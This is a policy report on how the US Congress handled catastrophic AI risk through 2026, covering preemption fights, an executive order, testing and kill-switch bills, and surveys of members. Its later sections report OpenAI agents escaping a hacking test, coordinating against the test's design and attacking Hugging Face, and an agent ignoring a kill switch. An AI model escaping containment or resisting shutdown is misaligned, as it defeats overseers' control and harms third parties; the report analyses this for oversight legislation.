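Much of the coalition from the summer returned to oppose the preemption plan. Its opponents in Congress included Republicans Josh Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene and Democrat Ed Markey. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also opposed it, and 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders against it. As in the summer, opponents focused on states' rights, scams, and chatbots that harm children. Catastrophic risk was again a minor theme, though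 preemption could have overridden California's SB 53, which was weeks away from taking effect.

This attempt was harder than the first because the NDAA, unlike the budget bill, needed 60 votes in the Senate and therefore Democratic support. The bill's managers were also reluctant to endanger a defense bill over AI. On 2 December, Scalise said the NDAA was not the best place for preemption and that leaders would look for another. The compromise text, released five days later, did not include preemption.

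Congressional leaders gave up on adding preemption of state AI laws to the defense bill before there was a vote, so there is no count of how many members objected. Republicans who disliked preemption, or who only thought the defense bill was the wrong place for it, never had to oppose Trump on the record. The episode is decent evidence that preemption lacked 60 votes in the Senate, but much weaker evidence about anyone's views on frontier AI.

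### Trump's executive order

On 11 December, with Ted Cruz at the signing, Trump issued an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Tech Policy Press summed it up as an attempt to restrict state AI regulation. It tells federal officials to do five main things:

1. The Attorney General sets up a task force within 30 days to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.
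2. The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days.
3. The department withholds some remaining broadband money from states with such laws, as far as federal law allows, and other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants.
4. Two agencies, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission, look for ways to override state laws using powers they already have.
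5. White House advisers draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

The draft bill must not preempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the states' own use of AI. There is no exception for laws on catastrophic risk. The exceptions apply only to the draft bill, so the task force could in principle sue over a child safety law.

### What an order can do without a statute

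An executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials. Under the Constitution, state law is overridden by the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress, and regulations that agencies issue with powers Congress has given them. An order with no such law behind it can't void a state law, so the order Trump signed did not release companies in California from SB 53.

Biden's AI order had faced the same limit. It could require companies to report on large training runs only because the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the government collect information from industry. Congress has never passed a comparable law that Trump could use against state AI rules.

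The task force therefore has to persuade judges, and its arguments vary in strength. One is that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California pork law that in practice forced farmers in other states to change how they kept their pigs. Like the pork law, SB 53 treats companies inside and outside the state the same way. The task force could also argue that state laws conflict with federal AI law, but there is very little federal AI law.

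Free speech is probably the best ground for a challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. A developer might argue that having to publish a plan for catastrophic risk is also forced speech. California could reply that the plan is closer to the safety information many industries must disclose. It is hard to predict which side would win.

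The threat to funding is more immediate. Agencies can attach new conditions to a grant only if Congress has let them. In 2018 an appeals court ruled against Trump's attempt to withhold money from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not approved that condition. The broadband program's statute gives the Commerce Department some say over leftover money, so the administration has an argument here. But it would have to explain why it could impose by order a condition much like the one the Senate removed from the budget bill in July.

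The FCC's position is even weaker. It regulates communications such as telephone service and broadcasting, and AI developers are not clearly in either business. Since the *Loper Bright* decision, courts would decide that question without deferring to the agency.

The order can still discourage states from regulating AI without winning in court. A governor with a small legal staff and many rural homes without broadband may decide that a new AI law isn't worth the trouble. This is probably the order's most important effect, but it is very hard to measure because nobody tracks the bills that legislators decide not to write. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed a version of the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

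The order also calls for legislation, which implies that the order alone is not enough. A later president could revoke it in a day, as Trump had done with Biden's. On 17 December, Democrats introduced a bill to deny the order federal funds. PolicySoup's *S. 3557 (119th)* (2025) lists the bill as referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, was unlikely to take it up.

### The results for 2025

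The table shows how far each of the year's main measures on catastrophic risk or loss of control had progressed by 31 December 2025. It includes the AI LEAD Act because people could have used it to sue after a catastrophe, although its sponsors wrote it mainly to address other harms.

| Measure | Republican sponsors | Democratic sponsors | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee (section 1535) | 1 on Rounds's bill | 1 on Rounds's bill | Law |
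| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | 3 in the Senate at introduction, 1 House lead | 3 in the Senate at introduction, 1 House lead | In committee |
| S. 2938, mandatory federal evaluation | 1 | 1 | In committee, with no hearing |
| AI LEAD Act, liability for developers | 1 | 1 | In committee |
| AGI Safety Act | 0 | 1 | Announced, with no bill introduced |

Every measure drafted as a bill had sponsors from both parties, so bipartisan sponsorship can't explain why only one became law. The steering committee's two big advantages were that it fitted naturally into a bill Congress passes every year and that no company had a reason to lobby against it. S. 2938 would have fined companies that refused to cooperate, and it was still in Cruz's committee.

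Congress was willing to put duties on technology companies for other reasons. In May, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, led by Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. Many of the other AI bills of 2025 addressed similar harms. A tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists House bills on AI-generated child pornography, sexual forgeries and the use of people's voices and likenesses, none of which had moved past introduction.

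## How widely members of Congress shared the concern at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, two of the 100 senators backed a bill to require federal testing of frontier models. Four others had backed a similar bill a year earlier. By one generous count, 14 of the 535 members of Congress had publicly voiced some worry about the safety of AGI, and none of them chaired a full committee. Nobody had surveyed members about losing control of AI, so these counts come from what members said and signed.

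### How much each kind of act reveals

Elite opinion means the views of people who can shape a decision directly, in this case the voting members of Congress. Outsiders can judge what a member believes only from public acts, which reveal more when the member has something to lose by them.

A remark in an interview takes almost no effort. Members get only a few minutes each to ask questions at a hearing, so Tokuda's and Dunn's questions in June are slightly stronger evidence of concern than a post on X would be. Cosponsoring a bill takes only a signature, but lobbyists and opponents can look it up for years. Sponsoring one usually takes staff time as well, though members do it often. The Senate numbers its bills in order, so by the time Hawley introduced S. 2938, senators had introduced nearly 3,000 bills in under nine months.

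A recorded vote is normally the most politically risky act for a member of Congress, because a member can't easily avoid it or take it back. But the risk depends on who opposes the member's position. Most senators risked little by joining 98 colleagues in voting against the moratorium on state AI laws. Blackburn took a much bigger risk when she withdrew from her deal with Cruz.

The political scientist David Mayhew gave the standard account of why members speak up about bills that won't pass. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), he treated members as people trying to win reelection, partly through "position taking", or publicly stating views that voters or interest groups will like. A senator who denounces AI companies pleases the same people whether or not their bill gets a hearing, so they have little reason to spend months pushing it through.

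Position taking can be sincere, since members often believe the popular things they say. Mayhew's argument implies only that statements and bill introductions can't show which members are sincere, and that what a member does afterward is better evidence.

Daniel Kessler and Keith Krehbiel argued in *Dynamics of Cosponsorship* (1996) that members use cosponsorship mainly to signal to one another rather than to voters. On that view, Blumenthal cosponsored S. 2938 to show other senators that it was not a Republican bill. But his support was not evidence that the middle of either party would accept it, because he and Hawley had both been unusually hostile to technology companies for years.

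### The names on the bills

S. 2938 had one cosponsor, Blumenthal, in November 2025 and at the end of the year. He is the only cosponsor named in the official text from the U.S. Congress. PolicyRisk lists a second, Marsha Blackburn, from 19 March 2026, so trackers give different totals depending on the month they date from.

Blackburn sits on the Commerce Committee, where the bill was pending, and chairs one of its subcommittees. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her position there might be enough to get the bill considered. In June 2026 she was still the only one of the committee's 28 members to have signed on to the bill, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

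S. 2938 had only one cosponsor, a poor result even for a bill that Hawley led. His GUARD Act gained six cosponsors in its first six weeks, while S. 2938, introduced a month earlier, gained no others. Both bills had the same lead sponsor and main Democratic partner, and both faced the government shutdown, so the difference probably reflects what senators thought of the bills, or at least what they thought was safe to cosponsor.

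Mandatory testing had somewhat wider support than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. The four cosponsors of Romney's 2024 bill were still in the Senate. Together with Hawley and Blumenthal, that made six sitting senators who had sponsored or cosponsored a bill requiring testing: two Republicans, three Democrats and an independent. Only Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covered loss of control.

Six senators sponsored or cosponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act when it was introduced. The bill would require less of companies than S. 2938, but Hawley was the only one of the six who also sponsored or cosponsored S. 2938 in 2025.

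Congress held no committee or floor vote in 2025 on mandatory federal testing, the year's central proposal. A vote would have been the most revealing evidence of how widely members shared the concern.

### What members said outside the hearings

Some of the strongest statements came from members who had no bill to promote. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, called AI "the most consequential technology in the history of humanity" on CNN on 28 December (Daniels, 2025, *Lawmakers sound the alarm on AI's impact on children, jobs*). In an op-ed, he asked whether AI was "an existential threat to human control of the planet", one of a long list of questions that also covered data centers and robot soldiers (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*).

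Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on X in November that AI was going to "destroy us" sooner than people thought unless regulation became a national priority at once. He was reacting to a case of misuse, Anthropic's report that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate most of a spying campaign.

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, came closer to expressing a fear of losing control when he said in the summer of 2025 that the race to be first in AI might also be "the race to be the first to lose control". The remark appears in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page of quotations on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, said he had become much more worried over five years because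 AI algorithms evolve somewhat like living things, many of which survive by deception.

Republican examples are scarcer and less direct. Hawley told a conservative conference in September that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", which is more a moral objection to the industry's ambitions than a prediction about machines. Nathaniel Moran of Texas called for investment in ways to interpret and control AI systems that do AI research, noting that Trump's action plan had identified both as important. Bruce Westerman of Arkansas said that humankind might have been better off not discovering AI, but added that "the cat's out of the bag" and that it was now a race.

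The quotations from Foster, Hawley, Moran and Westerman come from *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong and the broadest attempt to gather what members have said. For the post, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how far competition with China drove their views. The China score ran from 0, if competition played no part in the member's position, to 100, if it was the only motive.

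The author estimated that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, and named 21. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, or 28% of Congress. The table sorts the 21 by party and chamber, and counts members as worried about safety if the author labeled them that way, even with a "somewhat" or a "maybe".

| Group | Took AGI seriously | Also worried about safety | Chaired a full committee in 2025 |
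|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Democrats and Sanders | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| House Democrats | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Senate Republicans | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| House Republicans | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025, so no Democrat could chair a committee. The three chairmen in the House Republican column were Westerman at Natural Resources, Rick Crawford of Arkansas at Intelligence and Brett Guthrie of Kentucky at Energy and Commerce. The author labeled none of them as worried about safety. Guthrie compared winning "the war for AI" to having the world's reserve currency, and his committee had produced the moratorium on state AI laws. Taking AGI seriously doesn't necessarily make a member want to regulate it, and may lead a member to oppose regulation.

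The count of 14 worried members includes some weak cases. Mike Rounds is counted because he fears that "bad guys" will use AI to create pandemics, and Murphy because he worries about jobs and AI's effect on people's spiritual lives. The evidence for Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, is a podcast he recorded in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Without those three, the total is 11, and the only Republicans left are Hawley and Nathaniel Moran.

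The search also missed some members. Neal Dunn, who asked in June whether an AI system might turn on him, isn't among the 21, and neither are the four senators who cosponsored Romney's bill. The post labels Nancy Mace and Eric Burlison as concerned only about China, though both had prompted a House witness to talk about control in September. The number of members with some real worry about control could well be twice what the post suggests, which would still be about one in twenty.

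Its author called the scores noisy and the code hastily written, but had checked the published quotes. Most of the members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats. The author also thought moderates might be less worried than members at either end of the political spectrum, but a reader commented that this could be an illusion because Congress has few moderates. Another reader, who worked in politics, warned that a member can sincerely express concern about a problem and still vote against every bill that addresses it.

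There is some evidence of that gap between what members said and what they cosponsored. Sanders was the senior member on the Democratic side of the Senate labor committee, which had the whistleblower bill, and Murphy also sat on the committee. Neither had cosponsored the bill by June 2026. They may have had tactical reasons, since sponsors sometimes add members in pairs to keep a bill's support balanced between the parties. But cosponsoring would have been an easy way to act on what they were saying.

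Members who stayed silent didn't necessarily disagree, though Hawley and Blumenthal couldn't use their silence as support. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* described a serious shortage of technical knowledge among members and their staff, and members usually avoid subjects they don't understand. Some of the silent members later spoke up in response to news. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Rozen reported for Reuters that those reacting included lawmakers who seldom engaged forcefully in debates on AI.

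### Who signed the Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Signing was an easy way for members of Congress to declare their concern, because they had no bill text to defend and the signatories included both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

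No sitting member of Congress appears to have signed. In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures and advertised "seven former Members of Congress from both sides of the aisle", and it would surely have mentioned a current member too. One could have signed unnoticed among so many names, but that would hardly amount to taking a public position.

The contrast between former and sitting members fits Mayhew's argument, since former members no longer face voters or donors. But it doesn't prove that sitting members privately agreed. Members often avoid petitions they did not write, and a ban goes much further than the testing that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed. Neither senator appears to have signed, even though their bill raised the possibility of nationalization.

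### Surveys that came close

The closest thing to a census of members' views is NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, published in June 2026. NOTUS editor Anusha Mathur read public statements and bills, classed 256 members as critical, positive or mixed on AI, and emailed every member to check. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements, so about 9% of Congress took part.

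Nearly 70% of the Republicans Mathur sorted were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view. Mathur was measuring attitudes toward AI in general, so this split can't be compared directly with the one on AGI, which looks much less sharp. A Democrat could count as critical for worrying about privacy or defending state laws, and a Republican could count as positive for wanting faster permits for power plants, whatever either thought about a model that resists shutdown.

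When Mathur sent out her emails, staff for Democrats she had marked as critical called and wrote to object that the label was too simple, and she ended up with a dozen fewer in that category. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive. Democrats in 2026 evidently saw some danger in looking hostile to AI, which may help explain why so few had signed Hawley's bill a few months earlier.

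Other surveys polled congressional staff. These show what the people who draft bills and brief members think, but a young aide's opinion may differ from the member's.

| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| CNCT Capitol Pulse | Congressional aides | 86% said government, not industry, should come first in regulating AI |
| CNCT Capitol Pulse, reported by February 2026 | Congressional aides | 57% wanted a mix of federal and state rules, 37% federal rules only |
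| Punchbowl's Canvass, April 2026 | Senior aides | 11% thought a federal AI framework likely to pass by the end of the Congress |

*HILL STAFF VIEWS*, published by HillFaith, a website for congressional aides, reported the 57% figure without giving a sample size. The Institute for Family Studies repeated the figure in *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Republican and Democratic aides answered almost identically. This is consistent with the trouble party leaders had passing preemption, but the winning option was worded as a "reasonable combination" of rules, and few people reject an option described as reasonable.

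HillFaith explained that the 86% figure was the average of 77% among Republican aides and 96% among Democratic aides, which gives each party equal weight regardless of how many aides replied. Even so, a large majority of the Republican aides who responded put government ahead of private industry, though an aide could have given that answer while thinking only of deepfakes.

Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* shows how easily such results get inflated, because its headline refers to lawmakers but the outlet had surveyed top staffers. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) later reported that only 5% of senior Democratic aides and 18% of Republican ones expected a federal AI framework to pass, while 43% of all those surveyed expected protections for children online. These are forecasts rather than preferences, but members have little reason to spend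 effort on a bill that their own staff expect to fail.

Only one of these surveys included a direct question about loss of control, and it targeted national security professionals rather than members of Congress. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports 111 responses to a survey of more than 70 questions, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most respondents had worked in government, some of them in Congress. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%.

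Those very high numbers may not reflect the views of members with security experience. The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey, and 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy or strategy. The survey also began just after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared, and one of the researchers discusses this timing in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). Respondents ranked misuse by adversaries far ahead of other threats, with some 72% putting it in their top three, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding decisions to AI.

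### Studies of what Congress says and writes

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies the text of the hearings that Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 on subjects such as licensing, journalism and election deepfakes. The paper lists who testified and groups passages of one to six lines into themes. This is a sensible way to find assumptions that senators and witnesses shared, but it can't show how common those assumptions were in Congress, because Blumenthal chose the subjects and usually only interested senators attend and speak.

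The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* describes government studies as a popular choice in AI legislation. It suggests that members may prefer evaluations that give a general picture of a system, because the science of testing is new. S. 2938 and the Pentagon's AGI committee both fit that description. Sponsors may favor studies because they are worried or because they want to postpone a decision, and the text of a bill rarely shows which.

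### Members and the public

Polls from the same months suggest that the public was far more willing than Congress to restrict AI. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) cited a survey of 2,000 adults, released with the October statement, in which 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development. The same share of Congress would be about 340 members. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reported a September poll of 2,000 adults, conducted for an advocacy group, in which 63% said AI could be used in dangerous ways within a few years, 17% said it couldn't, and 20% were unsure.

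These polls probably overstate the gap. Groups campaigning for stricter rules released both, and the Demand Progress question gave biological weapons and blackmail as examples, which encourages people to say yes. Answering a poll takes even less effort than posting on X. People who favor a pause when asked may never think about it when they vote, and members respond to the issues that decide elections.

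But the direction of the difference is believable, because a less partisan source found something similar. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a security studies center at the University of Maryland, reported majorities in both parties for five AI proposals then before Congress. Respondents favored the proposals even though they were fairly persuaded by the argument that regulation might harm innovation, so members had room to do more than they did.

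### Conviction, hostility to Big Tech, or the race with China

The members who did express concern may have meant different things by it. A small group may have really believed that AI could escape control. Beyer and Foster are the best examples, because both understood the technology better than almost any of their colleagues and explained why they were worried. Blumenthal had been holding hearings on the subject since 2023. S. 2938 is also evidence of real concern, since senators who only wanted public approval had no need to define scheming or ask for nationalization plans that their press release did not mention.

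Alternatively, members may have disliked large technology companies and found a new reason to attack them. Hawley and Blumenthal promoted their bill mostly as a defense of workers and civil liberties against careless companies, and Hawley later dismissed talk about the end of the world. Katie Britt, one of the GUARD Act's Republican cosponsors, appeared on the same CNN program as Sanders in December, and Daniels reported that both wanted technology companies held accountable. Blackburn also fits this pattern, since her arguments about AI had nearly always been about children, musicians and conservatives.

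Hostility to Big Tech wasn't the whole explanation, though. It was common in the Senate, and S. 2938 was aimed at a handful of unpopular companies, yet Blumenthal was the only cosponsor of the GUARD Act who had signed on to it by early December. Most senators probably also needed to see a victim before they would support testing frontier models, and catastrophic risk hadn't produced one.

The third explanation is that members noticed the danger but cared more about beating China. On 6 November 2025, Chris Coons and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution on preserving America's "advantage and dominance" in AI. Coons said that the country's "prosperity and safety rests on our ability to win the AI race" (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). He had cosponsored the whistleblower bill six months earlier.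 He evidently saw no conflict between protecting people who report dangers and developing AI as fast as possible, and the two conflict only if a report gives the country a reason to slow down.

Mace was the bluntest about the priority of staying ahead of China, saying that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Blackburn partly shared this priority. The day before she joined S. 2938, the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced her own draft law, promising one national rulebook and victory in "the global race for AI supremacy".

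The largest group seems to have been members who were concerned about advanced AI but more concerned about China. It included nearly all the Republicans who took AGI seriously and some Democrats, such as Elissa Slotkin. Hostility to Big Tech explains Blackburn's position and much of Hawley's. Probably ten or fifteen members were truly convinced that people could lose control of AI. Most were House Democrats, who were in the minority and could ask good questions but couldn't schedule a vote. Sanders is hard to place because he believes both that AI may become uncontrollable and that a few billionaires shouldn't own it.

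### Limits on other countries

Support for international limits is a fairly good test of whether a member believes that nobody can control superintelligence. A member who believes this should want limits abroad as well as at home, because a system built in China would be just as dangerous to Americans. A member who mainly resents American companies has no particular reason to want a treaty, and one focused on the race with China may fear that a treaty would put the United States at a disadvantage.

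Few members met that test in 2025. Neither S. 2938 nor the NDAA's section on AGI called for an agreement with other countries. Tokuda and Moulton came closest at the June hearing, though Moulton was thinking mostly of weapons. No member appears to have introduced a bill or resolution that year for an agreement to limit superintelligence.

The public was again more ready to act than Congress, at least on a related question. CISSM found that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats among the public supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. People may find it easier to support a ban on a weapon they can picture, and countries have experience with treaties that ban weapons.

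Sanders later extended his concern to every country. In 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed banning systems that humanity cannot fully control "at home and around the world", according to Sanders's office.

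## What became of the proposals in 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring tests of frontier models, and S. 2938 does not appear to have had a hearing. Members had proposed bills that went further, including two bipartisan ones, introduced on 23 July, that would let the government suspend a model. Days before, OpenAI had found that its agents had probably broken into another company's systems. In September, senators tried and failed to agree on a bill. In November, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers, so from January 2027 Ted Cruz will no longer decide whether bills like S. 2938 get a hearing.

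### How a freeze on state laws became the FRONTIER Act

The first half of the year was mostly a continuation of the fight over state laws. In February, the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate to oppose a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Officials called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and it died in the state senate. President Trump had complained about a patchwork of 50 state regimes, but Fiefia's bill used the same compute threshold as California's SB 53 and had much the same requirements. The administration seems to have objected to the requirements themselves, not just to differences between states.

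Marsha Blackburn released her draft of national AI rules on 18 March. Two days later the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither appears to have led to a vote.

In June, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the House whistleblower bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the preemption, warning that technology companies would use it to get state laws struck down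 in court.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would preempt much less state law than the draft. States could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, but they could still regulate how people use AI and protect minors.

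That would have been a real loss for states all the same. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the kind of law the clause is aimed at. Under the 2025 moratorium, states would have lost those laws and received nothing in return. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would get federal duties that increase with the size of the developer:

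- Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to, would publish a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it, and would report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit.
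- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an independent verifier, licensed by the department, with access to its unredacted records at any time.

A verifier that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, its release or its use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require new evidence. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the company could go to court.

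This fixes the two biggest gaps in S. 2938: the bill would not let the government stop a dangerous model, and its release ban does not cover a company's internal use. It is also close to the model legislation that Green-Lowe promoted in 2025, which included private auditors and a small office that could refuse approval.

But developers would assess their own models, and the government would run no tests itself. Verifiers hired by developers would have a reason to please their clients. The sponsors evidently saw this problem, because the bill would have Congress's auditors report each year on how independent the verifiers were. The department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so a model trained with as little compute as DeepSeek's R1 would stay outside the law however dangerous it was.

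Verifiers would apply an even odder standard, checking whether a company had reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would add $100 billion to the economy but had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster might pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion, a tenth of the benefit. Most people who worry about catastrophic risk would reject that bet, particularly since the company would collect much of the benefit while other people would bear most of the loss.

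### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when many of them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and others that OpenAI had not released, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages that the test's design should have prevented. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

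The incident is a good test of S. 2938 because it is close to what Hawley and Blumenthal said they feared. If Congress had passed the bill on 29 September 2025, the day Hawley introduced it, the Energy Department would have had to start its program by 28 December, more than six months before the attack.

The ban on deployment would not have applied, because it covers only access that a developer gives to outsiders, and OpenAI was running the agents itself as a test. Their escape onto other people's computers would not count as deployment, because OpenAI had not chosen to give anyone access to them.

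The duty to cooperate probably would have applied, because it covers anyone who trains a model above the threshold, whether or not they release it. OpenAI doesn't publish its training figures, but its newest models very likely used at least 10^26 operations. So the department could have asked for the weights in the spring and had its own red team look for this kind of behavior. The department might have found it, or it might have been busy with another company's model, or tested one agent at a time and missed what happened when more than a thousand could talk to each other.

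The bill would have done very little after the attack. The break-in fits its definition of a loss-of-control scenario in several ways, because the agents operated beyond their intended scope and broke the rules of the test, but the bill attaches no consequence to meeting that definition. OpenAI would not have had to report the incident, and the department could not have ordered it to stop the agents or fined it for what they did. Officials would have learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public announcement and could then have demanded OpenAI's records. Their first plan would have been due about two months later, on 24 September 2026, and would presumably have included the attack.

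S. 2938 could therefore have applied to the models but not to the incident. It had the best chance of helping before the incident, through the containment advice that the program would have to develop, though companies could have ignored that advice too.

The FRONTIER Act would have done better on reporting, since it would require developers to report loss-of-control incidents to the department. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, said the escape was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". It is less clear that the Secretary could have issued an emergency order. The Secretary would have needed to find an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and the attack itself apparently fell far short of that. The Secretary could have argued that agents that had attacked one company might attack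 a hospital next, and a judge might have agreed.

### A kill switch with an exception for tests

On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the break-in as a reason for the bill. It also cites an episode in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The administration had used an old law to block the models even though it opposed AI regulation. Lieu's office called this an awkward use of the law, which is fair, since Congress wrote export controls to keep technology from foreigners, not to judge whether a product is safe.

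The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off those systems, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

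The definition of loss of control is better than the one in S. 2938. Disobeying an instruction counts only where the stakes are high, such as in critical infrastructure, so an airline's chatbot that offers too large a refund would probably not qualify.

Oddly, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) might not cover the Hugging Face case. In the text on Lieu's website, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a structured test. The Secretary could argue that the test ended when the agents left it, and the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But "other structured testing" has no such condition, so OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that the government had no power to act.

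This was probably unintentional. The exception sensibly keeps testers, who try to provoke bad behavior, from triggering a federal order every time they succeed. The text's drafting stamp is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters were unlikely to have had it in mind. Congress could fix the clause by adding that the exception ends when a system affects anything outside the test.

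A bigger limit is that the Secretary could use the shutdown power only after an incident. If a test showed that a model could design a virus, the Secretary would have to wait for something to happen outside the test. A switch also works only on computers that the company controls. If an agent had copied itself elsewhere, turning off the original would not stop the copy. Tom's Hardware describes a case in which an OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and someone had to stop it manually.

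Lieu said on CNBC that the bill had to pass in 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Mark Beall, who had warned the House in June 2025 about two races, and Brad Carson of ARI both endorsed the bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that members had still not agreed on any federal framework.

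### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went much further on 3 September, the day OpenAI released a model called Astra. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator was operating. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Tom's Hardware reported that the bill would set a prison term of up to 20 years. It would also have the government seek agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

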